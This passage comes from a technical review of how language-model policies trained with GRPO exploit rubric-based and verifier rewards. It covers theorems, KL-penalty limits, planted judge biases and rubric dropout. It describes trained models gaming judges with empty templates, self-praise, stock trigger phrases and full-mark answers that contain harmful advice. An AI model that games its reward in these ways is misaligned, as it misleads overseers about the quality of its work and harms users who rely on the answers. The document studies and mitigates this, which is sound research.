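Theorems can describe where training would end up if it ran forever, which no experiment can show. Several bear on whether exploitation of a reward has a limit, but each depends on assumptions about how errors arise, and rubric rewards violate many of these assumptions.

### Three quantities that might have a limit

The score has a limit by construction, because a weighted share of criteria can't exceed 1. But a policy that earns 1.0 on every prompt could be writing excellent answers or nothing but tricks. The quantities that matter are the share of answers that exploit the reward and the true quality lost as a result. Compared with a policy that writes only honest answers,

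loss of quality = share of exploiting answers × (honest quality − exploiting quality)

A limit on the share of answers that exploit the rubric also limits the loss in average value, but a large share need not mean a large loss. Suppose honest answers are worth 0.70. If the trick is a stock phrase added to sound advice, an exploiting answer might be worth 0.65, so the average falls by only 0.05 even when every answer contains the phrase. If the trick replaces the advice and the answer is worth 0.20, the average falls by 0.10 when only 20% of answers use it.

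### Random errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) ask whether a faulty checker only slows training or can also reverse it. They assume the checker makes random errors at fixed rates, as in the simple noise model described earlier. In that model, J, the average gap in reward between good and bad answers, is 1 minus the sum of the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection.

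Let p be the probability that the policy writes a bad answer. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so good and bad answers differ by J/σ in average advantage. A training step then changes the log-odds of a bad answer by −p(1 − p)J/σ times the learning rate η. The factor p(1 − p) appears because learning requires both kinds of answer to compare. Converting log-odds back into a probability brings in the same factor again, so

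rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · [p(1 − p)]²

Everything here except J is positive, so the direction of change depends only on the sign of J. If J is above 0, the share of bad answers falls toward zero, however noisy the checker is. If J is 0, the share doesn't change on average, and if J is below 0, it grows until bad answers dominate. The size of J affects only the speed. Training with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker.

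Rad and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping the verdicts of unit tests while training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python problems. Each result is an average over five runs.

| J | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
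| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The experiment clearly shows the reversal below zero, but it gives weaker evidence that noise leaves the endpoint unchanged, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind. The formula may explain why the two runs at J = 0.3 also differ. When 87% of answers are bad, a checker that rejects all bad answers and most good ones gives few rewards, so σ is small. Dividing by σ then makes the early signal about 2.3 times as strong as it is with the checker that accepts most bad answers.

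A KL penalty changes the predicted endpoint of training. The policy settles where the reward's pull balances the pull back toward the starting policy. A noisier checker weakens the reward's pull, so the policy settles closer to where it started than it would with a less noisy checker, and more training can't close that gap.

Gupta and Joshi report results that J does not predict, even when errors are random. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was 0.4. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark from purely random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers dispute whether that gain came from the training algorithm, the model's existing abilities or benchmark problems it had already seen.

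### What the model predicts for the weak medical judge

If answers truly met 30% of the medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, credited 14.7% of the unmet criteria and rejected 22.7% of the met ones. J is then 1 − 0.147 − 0.227, or about 0.63. The exact percentage hardly matters, since J would be 0.53 at 20% and 0.66 at 40%.

If the same error rates applied to every criterion in every answer, the expected reward would be

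0.147 + 0.626 × (true share of criteria met)

This line always rises, so any policy that increased its expected reward would also meet more criteria. Training would take perhaps 1.6 times as long, with no other harm. The average reward could never exceed 0.77, even for perfect answers.

In the actual run, the training reward kept rising after the reference panel's score had levelled off. Wrong credits became more common, which also contradicts the model. With a constant error rate, they would become rarer as the policy meets more criteria, falling from 10.3% to 8.1% of all criteria if the share truly met rose from 30% to 45%.

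J can mislead because it averages over answers that the judge treats differently. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of good answers, rejects all ordinary bad ones, and always accepts one unusual kind of bad answer. If that kind makes up 1% of bad answers, J is 0.79, which looks safe. But the unusual answers earn an average reward of 1.0 and the good ones 0.8, so training favours the unusual answers. As they replace ordinary bad answers, J falls, reaching −0.2 when they are the only bad answers left.

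### The limit that a KL penalty sets

A KL penalty does limit errors that the policy can trigger. Applying the earlier formula, starting probability × e^(reward/β), to an exploit and an honest answer gives

odds of the exploit = starting odds × e^(Δ/β)

where Δ is the exploit's extra reward. Suppose the untrained policy writes one exploit for every million honest answers, and the exploit earns 0.2 more but is worth 0.4 less in true quality.

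| β | Odds of the exploit | Share of exploiting answers | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 to 18,000 | 0.005% | 0.00002 |
| 0.02 | 1 to 45 | 2.2% | 0.009 |
| 0.015 | 1 to 1.6 | 38% | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 485 to 1 | 99.8% | 0.40 |

These limits hold however long training continues, because the formula describes where it ends up. But they are sensitive to β. Halving it from 0.02 to 0.01 can take an exploit from a small share of answers to almost all of them. When β is zero, any exploit with a positive Δ eventually displaces the honest answer. Rad and colleagues set β to zero in their experiments, so their runs had no such limit.

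To choose a safe β, a developer would need to know Δ and the starting odds for exploits that nobody has found yet. Restarting training with the current policy as the new reference weakens the limit. Two rounds at β = 0.02 multiply the odds by e¹⁰ twice, which gives the same 485 to 1 as one round at 0.01. The penalty also holds back good answers, because the same formula applies to a rare, excellent answer that earns 0.2 more than an ordinary one.

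One can derive a limit without knowing anything about the exploit, but it is too loose to be useful. At the optimum, the KL divergence can't exceed the gain in reward divided by β, since otherwise the policy would do better by not moving. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how far the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can shift:

loss of quality ≤ √(gain in reward / 2β)

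For a reward gain of 0.4 at β = 0.02, the right-hand side is 3.2, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 only when β is above 0.2. With a penalty that strong, training can raise an answer's probability relative to one that scores 0.4 lower by a factor of at most about 7, which leaves little room for learning.

Real training may stop well short of the optimum, partly because the policy has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it. One pass over 20,000 prompts with 16 answers each produces 320,000 answers, so an exploit that occurs once per million answers has about a 27% chance of appearing at least once. Every further pass adds another chance, so this delays exploitation rather than bounding it.

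### Which triggers take hold

Egashira and colleagues, who planted the "python" and "Certainly" errors in an arithmetic checker, also tested random errors in the same setting. When the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, Qwen's final accuracy fell by 3.4 points, far less than with either planted error.

To explain why triggers differ, they defined a phrase's conditional advantage as the average advantage, before training and under the correct checker, of answers containing that phrase. A positive value means those answers tend to be better than other answers to the same question. They then trained OLMo3-7B with about 60 different three-word phrases as triggers, one run per phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern.

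| Trigger phrase | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Phrases that accompany good answers spread along with those answers, and true reward then levels off early. Phrases that accompany bad answers may spread or disappear. "Let me verify" was rare enough to disappear as the policy learned to calculate, but "Reason step by" was so common that the policy learned to earn reward by just repeating the prompt. The team chose triggers that appeared in 5% to 15% of answers, so these runs don't show what happens when an exploit appears in only one in a million.

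An unreliable trigger is much less dangerous. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's accuracy recovered after an initial fall. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally. This is probably because honest calculation can eventually earn an average reward of about 0.9, which is more than the exploit earns at 80% or 50% but less than the 1.0 it earns when the trigger always works. Exploitation can therefore be limited even without a KL penalty, if honest answers can earn more than exploits and the policy learns to write them in time.

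That condition is harder to meet with rubrics. Judges repeat their mistakes nearly every time, so a trick that works once will usually keep working. Honest answers also earn far less than full marks, which leaves plenty of room for a trick to raise the reward. Even after training with the strong judge, the medical policy met only 42.5% of the criteria for required content.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied a task closer to a rubric but with an exact true reward. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The policy explains which features determined the decision. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered.

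One of their faulty rewards checks whether the explanation names the right features but ignores any irrelevant ones it adds, much like a rubric that only has criteria for required content. In training on this reward, the explanations named more and more features. The reward ended at 0.974, but the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.692. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to 0.871. The fall did not depend on judge errors, since the faulty reward correctly recorded which of the right features each explanation named.

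Arunkumar and colleagues also looked for warning signs before training. They measured how often each faulty reward scored the worse of two prepared explanations higher, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. The reward that ignored irrelevant features scored the worse explanation higher 13.2% of the time, and a reward with 15% random noise did so 14.3% of the time. Yet the policy exploited the first reward, while the noise in the second only weakened the signal. The team could predict the type of failure from these two measurements and a short trial run. The amount of damage varied too much between set-ups to predict, so the method can't put a bound on it.

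### Errors among the best answers

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about which errors matter most under a KL penalty. Give each answer a true rank from 0 to 1 among the untrained policy's answers, so that 0.9 means better than 90% of them. The proxy reward shuffles these ranks. If t(u) is the true rank of the answer with proxy rank u, the trained policy's average true rank is

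∫₀¹ t(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

The KL divergence is the same for every shuffle, so one can compare different errors at the same distance from the starting policy. The exponential gives by far the most weight to answers with the highest proxy ranks. Four worked cases show how much this matters.

| Proxy ranking | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
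| Worst 10% in reverse order | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Best 10% in reverse order | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Best 1% and worst 1% swapped | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

Scoring errors among the worst answers barely reduce the trained policy's quality. Reversing the order of the best 10% reduces it by at most 0.10, because those answers are all good. Giving top scores to a few terrible answers does far more damage. Such answers make up only 1% of the untrained policy's output, but with a weak enough penalty, the trained policy writes almost nothing else.

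The theorem assumes that equally good answers get equal proxy scores. A judge that rewards a stock phrase breaks this assumption, but the formula still works if t(u) is the average true rank of all answers with proxy rank u. The theorem also assumes that every answer has a distinct rank, but a rubric with five criteria can give only a few scores. With ties, the integral becomes a sum over the possible scores, and the exponential is still largest for the highest score.

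One way to think about unlimited training is to let β approach zero. The policy then writes only answers with the highest available score, in the same relative proportions as the untrained policy did, so its final quality is the average true quality of those answers. In the chest-pain example, they are the answers that the judge marks as meeting all five criteria, including any that also recommend a tenfold overdose of aspirin. Exploitation is bounded if answers with full marks are good on average. Searching for bad answers that get full marks is therefore a sensible test of a rubric, though the answers that matter may be too rare to find.

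### Older theorems about imperfect rewards

Skalse and colleagues proved that ruling out reward hacking entirely is almost impossible. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the main condition, which is roughly that a policy can be adjusted slightly in every direction. Under that condition, raising the proxy reward can lower the true reward unless the two always rank policies the same way or one of them is constant.

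A policy's expected reward is the sum of each answer's probability times its reward, so each reward function has one direction of steepest increase in the space of policies. If the proxy and the true reward have different directions, some small change to the policy will increase one and decrease the other.

For example, the chest-pain rubric gives answers B and D a score of 0.50 and A a score of 0.75. Suppose the true quality is 0.70 for B, 0.30 for D and 0.80 for A. A policy that always writes B has an expected reward of 0.50. Switching to D nine times in ten and A once in ten raises the expected reward to 0.525 but lowers the expected true quality from 0.70 to 0.35.

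This result applies to practically every rubric, but it shows only that a harmful change exists. Training may never make that change, and the loss may be tiny. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of no loss, but a small bound on the loss is still possible. For this reason, *Correlated Proxies* criticises the definition of unhackability as clearly too restrictive. The finite-criteria theorem has a similar weakness, since it too shows only that a bad case exists.

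Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies, some useful proxy is safe. This result applies to the finitely many versions of a policy that a training run saves, but a developer would need to know the true reward and those versions in advance to construct the safe proxy.

Their example of a cleaning robot gives a more practical test. If three rooms matter equally, rewarding the robot for cleaning two of them is safe, but rewarding it for only one is not, because it may clean that room and neglect the other two. By the same reasoning, a rubric with correct weights is safe only if everything it omits matters no more, in total, than the smallest possible difference between two scores. In the chest-pain rubric that difference is 1 point out of 12, and drug doses alone surely matter more than that.

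Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how optimising a proxy can cause unlimited harm when it omits some of the attributes people value. In their model, all the attributes compete for a shared resource, so improving one eventually means giving up some of another. If optimisation converges, it drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value, because any resource spent on that attribute could have raised the proxy instead. The final state falls below any given level of utility if those lowest values are low enough and good states can't involve unlimited amounts of any attribute.

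Answers do face this kind of trade-off, since words used on one point leave less space and attention for others. The medical policy's answers became more complete and much less concise, as the model would predict. But the theorem assumes that more of a listed attribute always increases the reward, whereas a yes-or-no criterion adds nothing further once an answer meets it. The pressure on omitted qualities would therefore end once an answer met every criterion, although policies seldom reach that point.

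True quality on a scale from 0 to 1 also has a floor, so the loss is bounded. If quality is a weighted sum and the rubric omits qualities worth 30% of it, neglecting them can lower quality by at most 0.30, provided that the listed criteria have the right weights and the judge makes no mistakes. This tighter bound isn't useful because quality isn't really a sum. An answer that recommends a fatal dose of a drug is worthless, however many other criteria it meets.

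In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied how well a KL penalty limits exploitation of a proxy reward. The answer depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the starting policy and performing no better than it.

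For example, suppose a model initially has a one-in-a-trillion chance of giving an answer whose reward is too high by a million. Raising that chance to one in a thousand increases the average reward by 1,000, but the KL divergence from the initial model is only about 0.02. True quality hardly changes because 99.9% of answers are unchanged. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, the optimal policy's true quality keeps rising as the KL penalty is relaxed.

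A rubric reward lies between 0 and 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed. The limit on the score helps only by preventing a tiny change in the policy from producing an enormous reward. But the favourable half of the theorem requires errors to be independent of quality, and rubric errors aren't, because a trick often gains its extra reward by replacing useful content. In the earlier example, an exploit that added only 0.2 to the reward still came to dominate the policy at β = 0.01.

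### What outside checks can guarantee

Gupta and Joshi think the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) partly fills this gap for a simpler algorithm that follows the reward gradient without GRPO's normalization. Their checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, and they track the hacked share, the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong.

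Wrong answers that the checker accepts contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share, so hacking can reinforce itself. Learning to answer correctly may counter this if it also makes the hacks less likely. In a small simulation, correctness rose throughout when the hacked share began at 10%, rose and then fell when it began at 30%, and fell throughout when it began at 50%. The same checker can therefore raise or lower correctness, depending on the initial policy.

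Moya and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a repair using the checker's verdicts alone. If the checker accepts two kinds of answer and only one kind is right, the prompts, answers, rewards and gradients are the same whichever kind it is. Any method that relies only on these makes the same changes to the policy in both cases, so a change that removes wrong answers in one case removes right answers in the other. This applies to a KL penalty too. A person or model that reads the answers can do better, but only by using outside knowledge of what a good answer is.

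With such knowledge, a bound becomes possible. Suppose an auditor finds accepted answers that are wrong, and training pushes their probability down in a way that leaves the overall acceptance rate rising as before. Then at time t

hacked share ≤ (starting share) · e^(−λκt) + D/(4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

where λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it moves the policy, and D is the greatest pressure toward hacking during training. The first term dies away and the second approaches D/(4λκ). If D is 1 and λκ is 5, the hacked share eventually stays below 5%.

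In a test with a small language model, the task was to replace a string of digits, but the checker tested only the last two. Ordinary GRPO ended with 99.4% of answers accepted and 2.2% correct. When the team audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and applied the correction, 95.2% were correct.

The bound holds only while the audits cover every kind of hack the policy produces and the correction stays effective. In the digit task, one kind of hack accounted for most of the problem, and the auditor always knew the right answer. A policy trained on rubrics can develop new hacks that earlier audits missed, and its auditor would be another judge or a person, either of which can also be wrong.

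## How long training on a fixed rubric keeps improving answers

The theorems describe where training ends up if it never stops. Real runs, which last a few hundred steps, show how soon answers stop improving and how far quality falls afterwards.

### Runs that continued past their peak

*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, has the clearest curves. The team trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 600 steps, about 1.3 passes over the prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered test questions from outside the training data, and both GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers against the same criteria. The team used Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for these tests because it costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

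On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. The reference score fell much more steeply in science. On 368 research questions from the ResearchQA benchmark, it peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and was about 22 points lower by step 600.

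By then, GPT-4o-mini marked 89.5% of the science criteria as met, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked only 46.0% as met. Many answers had turned into templates with repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer from late in training ran until it hit the length limit.

The reward on the training prompts was also close to its ceiling, averaging 98.0% in medicine and 94.8% in science over the last 200 steps. Few real differences between answers remained to learn from, so much of the late training signal may have come from noise and judge errors, which GRPO's normalization amplifies. The reward from fixed rubrics approached its ceiling much sooner in *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on long tasks. It reached the mid-90s within about 25 steps and stopped distinguishing between attempts.

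A newer training judge doesn't necessarily prevent the decline. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench twice, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-5.4-mini. A panel of three stronger models graded held-out answers, counting a criterion as met only if all three agreed. In both runs, the training reward rose while the panel's score declined.

Fan and Yoon also tested why the reward holds up. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. Some of the original answers may never have met the criterion, which would inflate these rates. But if the rates are roughly right, a policy that stops including the required content loses little reward.

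Judges without rubrics can produce the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write stories, using a judge of the same size that chose the better of two. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes served as the reference. The reference judge's rating of the model peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the training judge's rating rose. On the usual Elo scale, the reference judge would choose the peak version's stories over the step-460 version's about 85% of the time.

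### What a constant bias cannot explain

Even if GPT-4o-mini is consistently generous and Claude Sonnet 4.6 consistently strict, that difference alone can't make their score curves move in opposite directions. If one judge always scores answers 20 points too high and the other always scores them 10 points too low, a 5-point change in true quality moves both scores by 5 points in the same direction, and the curves stay 30 points apart.

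If judges are better than chance and have fixed error rates, their expected scores also rise as answers truly meet a larger share of the criteria. So when one judge's score rises and the other's falls, at least one judge's error rates must be changing as the policy changes.

The curves alone don't show which judge's errors are changing. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that the reference judge's errors might depend on the policy too. That judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could for instance score answers too harshly as they grow longer and more formulaic.

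The team therefore looked at individual verdicts and at the answers. In at most 3.1% of all verdicts, GPT-4o-mini rejected a criterion that Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted, so nearly all the disagreement came from GPT-4o-mini accepting criteria that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected. But an overly strict reference judge would produce the same imbalance. The templates are more convincing evidence, because a person can see that a placeholder list contains no advice.

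A late decline can also have causes other than reward hacking. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a run in which the score on validation prompts fell from 0.795 at step 25 to 0.629 at step 45. The average score on the training prompts also fell, from 0.825 in the third pass over the data to 0.698 in the fifth. The policy was getting worse even by the standard it was trained on, which looks more like unstable training than exploitation.

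### Dropping part of the rubric at each step

The fix proposed in *Rubric Dropout* removes a new random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step and computes the reward from the rest, always keeping at least three. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge marks every criterion anyway, so the method requires no extra judging.

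Removing criteria at random is meant to make it harder to gain reward through a single criterion. Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 5 points, one through a single 5-point criterion and the other through five 1-point criteria. If each criterion has a one-in-two chance of removal, the expected lead is 2.5 points for both answers, but its standard deviation is 2.5 for the first and only 1.1 for the second. The model should therefore learn tricks that satisfy one criterion more slowly than it learns to give answers that are better in many ways. The team offers this as an intuition and doesn't claim to have established the mechanism.

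The table shows the reference judge's scores. "Late" is the average from step 400 to step 600.

| Model and share dropped | Medical peak | Medical late | Science peak | Science late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, none | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 8B, 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 8B, 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, none | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 4B, 30% | 28.0 | 23.9 | 62.6 | 47.0 |
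| 4B, 50% | 28.8 | 26.2 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, none | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 1.7B, 30% | 20.1 | 18.0 | 53.6 | 36.8 |
| 1.7B, 50% | 19.8 | 16.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

Dropout barely changed the peaks but usually reduced the later decline. In science with the 8B model, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak to step 600 without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. Dropout therefore mainly helps developers who train past the peak.

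The medical gains are small enough to be due to chance. Two runs of the 4B medical experiment with 50% dropout had late averages of 26.2, the figure in the table, and 23.1, slightly below the 23.2 without dropout. The 8B model's results at other dropout rates are also uneven, with late averages of 28.7 at 20%, 28.5 at 40% and 27.7 at 60%. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, though it comes from only one run with dropout and one without.

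Measuring a decline from the peak also exaggerates it, because the highest of about 30 noisy measurements is usually too high. If random variation between checkpoints had a standard deviation of 1 point, a level curve would appear to fall by about 2 points from its peak. The 8B medical run with 50% dropout, whose late average was 1.4 points below its peak, may therefore not have declined, although the science runs clearly did.

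A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria together. If two criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, independent dropout keeps at least one of them 75% of the time, while block dropout keeps them 50% of the time. Late scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher with block dropout than with independent dropout, but the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weaker of the two 4B medical runs. Block dropout scored 0.3 points lower than the better run.

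### Whether dropout sets a limit

*Rubric Dropout* tests whether its method "merely postpones collapse" by extending the 8B runs with no dropout and with 50% dropout to two full passes over the data, or about 920 steps. The dropout runs kept their advantage after the peak in both medicine and science.

That result is compatible with dropout only delaying the loss of quality. In science, the run with 50% dropout lost quality at about three quarters of the rate of the run without it. At that pace, it would reach the same 21.5-point loss about 125 steps later. At any step in between, the dropout run would still look better.

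Some evidence suggests that dropout does more than slow the policy down. If it only slowed the same process, runs with and without dropout should have equal quality when the training judge gives them equal amounts of wrong credit. When the judge wrongly credited 40% of the medical criteria, the reference score was 31.3% with dropout and 28.5% without. In science, at 35% wrong credit, the scores were 52.5% and 50.8%. In the longer runs, dropout's advantage at matched levels of wrong credit ranged from 0.2 to 2.5 points in medicine and averaged 1.6 points in science. These differences are again small for single runs.

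There is also reason to doubt that dropout could cap the damage, because an answer that the judge credits on every criterion also gets full marks on any subset of them. Dropout therefore leaves the highest-scoring answers unchanged, including any that get full marks through tricks. It changes how quickly and by what route the policy reaches them. On this evidence, dropout reduces the damage over several hundred steps, but nothing suggests that the damage would stay under a fixed bound if training continued.

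### Rubrics that separate good answers from better ones

Zhang and colleagues tried to delay the decline by improving the rubric before training. They began with 16 answers to each prompt from 16 strong models. GPT-4.1 compared the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric and revised the criteria to reflect differences in their quality. They then repeated the process with the new rubric.

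In one example, a girl had chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers correctly diagnosed a blood clot behind the eye and tied at 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added, among other things, a criterion for saying that the patient needs urgent imaging. Only one answer said so, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts and 1,147 financial ones, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. GPT-4.1, the reference judge, compared the policy's answers with those of a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. In runs of normal length, the policy won 21.7% of medical comparisons with the initial rubrics and 34.4% with the most refined ones. In finance, the refined rubrics raised its win rate from 37.2% to 49.6%.

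When Zhang and colleagues trained for longer, the quality of answers from policies trained on the initial rubrics, or on rubrics from a single pair of answers, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Refining the rubrics on several varied pairs of strong answers delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so refinement may have taught the policy that model's preferences. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup to keep disagreements between the rubric writer and the judge from obscuring the effect of refinement. Scores on HealthBench and PRBench, which use experts' criteria, followed the same pattern, so GPT-4.1's preferences alone don't explain the later decline.

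### How soon a policy finds a planted bias

Nobody knows in advance which tricks will work on an ordinary judge, so Wang and colleagues built known ones into the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, and a second copy of the judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The score without the bonus was the reference. They tested four features on medical conversations from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with checkable constraints.

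Exploitation appeared in six of the eight runs. For each run, the team also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. The ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a bad answer has it. A good answer is one that scores above 0.5 without the bonus. If 20% of good answers and 10% of bad ones contain a phrase, the odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 9, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in bad answers.

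The last column compares each policy with one trained without a bonus. The comparison uses HealthBench for the medical task and IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the other task.

| Task | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closing | 1.02 | Step 68 | 4.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 3.0 |
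| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 11.3 |
| HealthBench | Rigid format | – | Not seen | – |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 9.6 |
| VerInstruct | Polite closing | – | Not seen | – |

Within each task, exploitation began earlier when the odds ratio was higher, probably because GRPO reinforces whole answers. If an answer scores well because its advice is good, training also reinforces its closing phrase, so the policy uses the phrase more and receives the bonus more often. For a feature found mostly in bad answers, the bonus has to be large enough to make up for those answers' otherwise low scores.

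Six runs are too few to be conclusive. If the odds ratio had no effect, three runs would still fall in this order one time in six, and both sets of three would do so one time in 36. None of the ratios is far above 1, so the evidence mainly shows that tricks associated with bad answers take longer to find. The experiments with planted words in an arithmetic checker offer some support, since phrases that accompanied good answers also spread with them there.

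The tricks that took longest to find did the most damage. Self-praise began to increase reward only after 460 steps or more, but the two policies that used it lost 9.6 and 11.3 points, more than any others. On HealthBench, the self-praising policy scored 36.1%, below the untrained model's 42.8%. This may be because self-praise tends to replace or accompany poor content. A long period without exploitation therefore doesn't mean the eventual loss will be small.

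After a model discovers a trick, the trick still has to spread through its answers. In most runs, the share of high-scoring answers that used the trick rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of its discovery. The rigid format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the model to write. When directly instructed to use it, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with 95% or more for the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 didn't make the format spread faster, and with either bonus it reached 30% of high-scoring answers near step 311. The same increase did speed up the spread of particular words in medical answers, which reached 60% at step 100 instead of step 168.

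These dates don't predict when a policy would exploit an ordinary judge. A bonus of 0.5 is half the score's range of 0 to 1, while real biases are probably smaller, more numerous and harder to tell apart. The score without the bonus also only approximates quality. When two of the researchers marked a sample of answers by hand, their scores differed from it by 0.095 on average.

### When the decline starts depends on the measure

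In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical policies scored higher on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria after training. But their appropriateness, measured by physicians' consensus criteria, had already fallen by 20 points at step 50. Appropriateness fell early in all three training runs.

*Rubric Dropout* measured quality with prompt-specific criteria, so its medical policy may have been getting worse in other ways well before measured quality peaked at step 240. The peak is best read as the latest point at which quality could have started to fall.

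*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tried a KL penalty with β = 0.04. The penalty protected appropriateness, but only because the policy learned so little that its answers stayed close to the untrained model's in scores and length. The training prompts were not the problem, since a model trained to imitate good answers to prompts from the same dataset reached an appropriateness of 66.3, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model.

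### Never or not yet

Two of the eight runs with planted biases ended without exploitation. In both, the rewarded feature was unusual for the task, such as a polite closing in an instruction-following answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely produced the feature and would have needed much more training to learn that it raised the reward, but they didn't extend the runs to test this.

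The same uncertainty applies to any run that ends before a decline, including the one in which Mahmoud and colleagues found a flat exploitation rate with a strong judge. Suppose exploitation has the same chance h of beginning at every step. A run then lasts 600 steps without it with probability

(1 − h)⁶⁰⁰

If the chance h of exploitation starting at each step is 0.5%, it begins after 200 steps on average, but a 600-step run still has about a 5% chance of showing none. One clean run of that length therefore can't confidently rule out a trick that would typically appear much earlier. Ten clean runs would be far more informative, but nearly every configuration in *Rubric Dropout* had only one run. Even ten would provide little evidence about tricks that become possible only later, once the policy has acquired new abilities.

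Training steps are also a poor unit for comparing studies. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times that of *Rubric Dropout*, so their policy could move much further in the same number of steps. In their work on reward models, Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting quality against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

Most of these policies have 8 billion parameters or fewer. A more capable model might find tricks that they missed, or it might learn to give good answers before finding any. Language models also made nearly all the quality measurements. If a policy learned to mislead the reference judge too, its curve would keep rising, as happened in the 1,200-step experiments with reasoning judges. So a level or rising curve could mean that exploitation has a limit, that it hasn't started yet, or that the reference judge can't detect it.

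## Whether revising the rubric during training stops the exploitation

On the revision view, a rubric should change as soon as the policy finds a way to exploit it. If the changes keep pace with the policy, exploitation might stay under a limit even if the policy could exploit every version of the rubric.

### How a revision works

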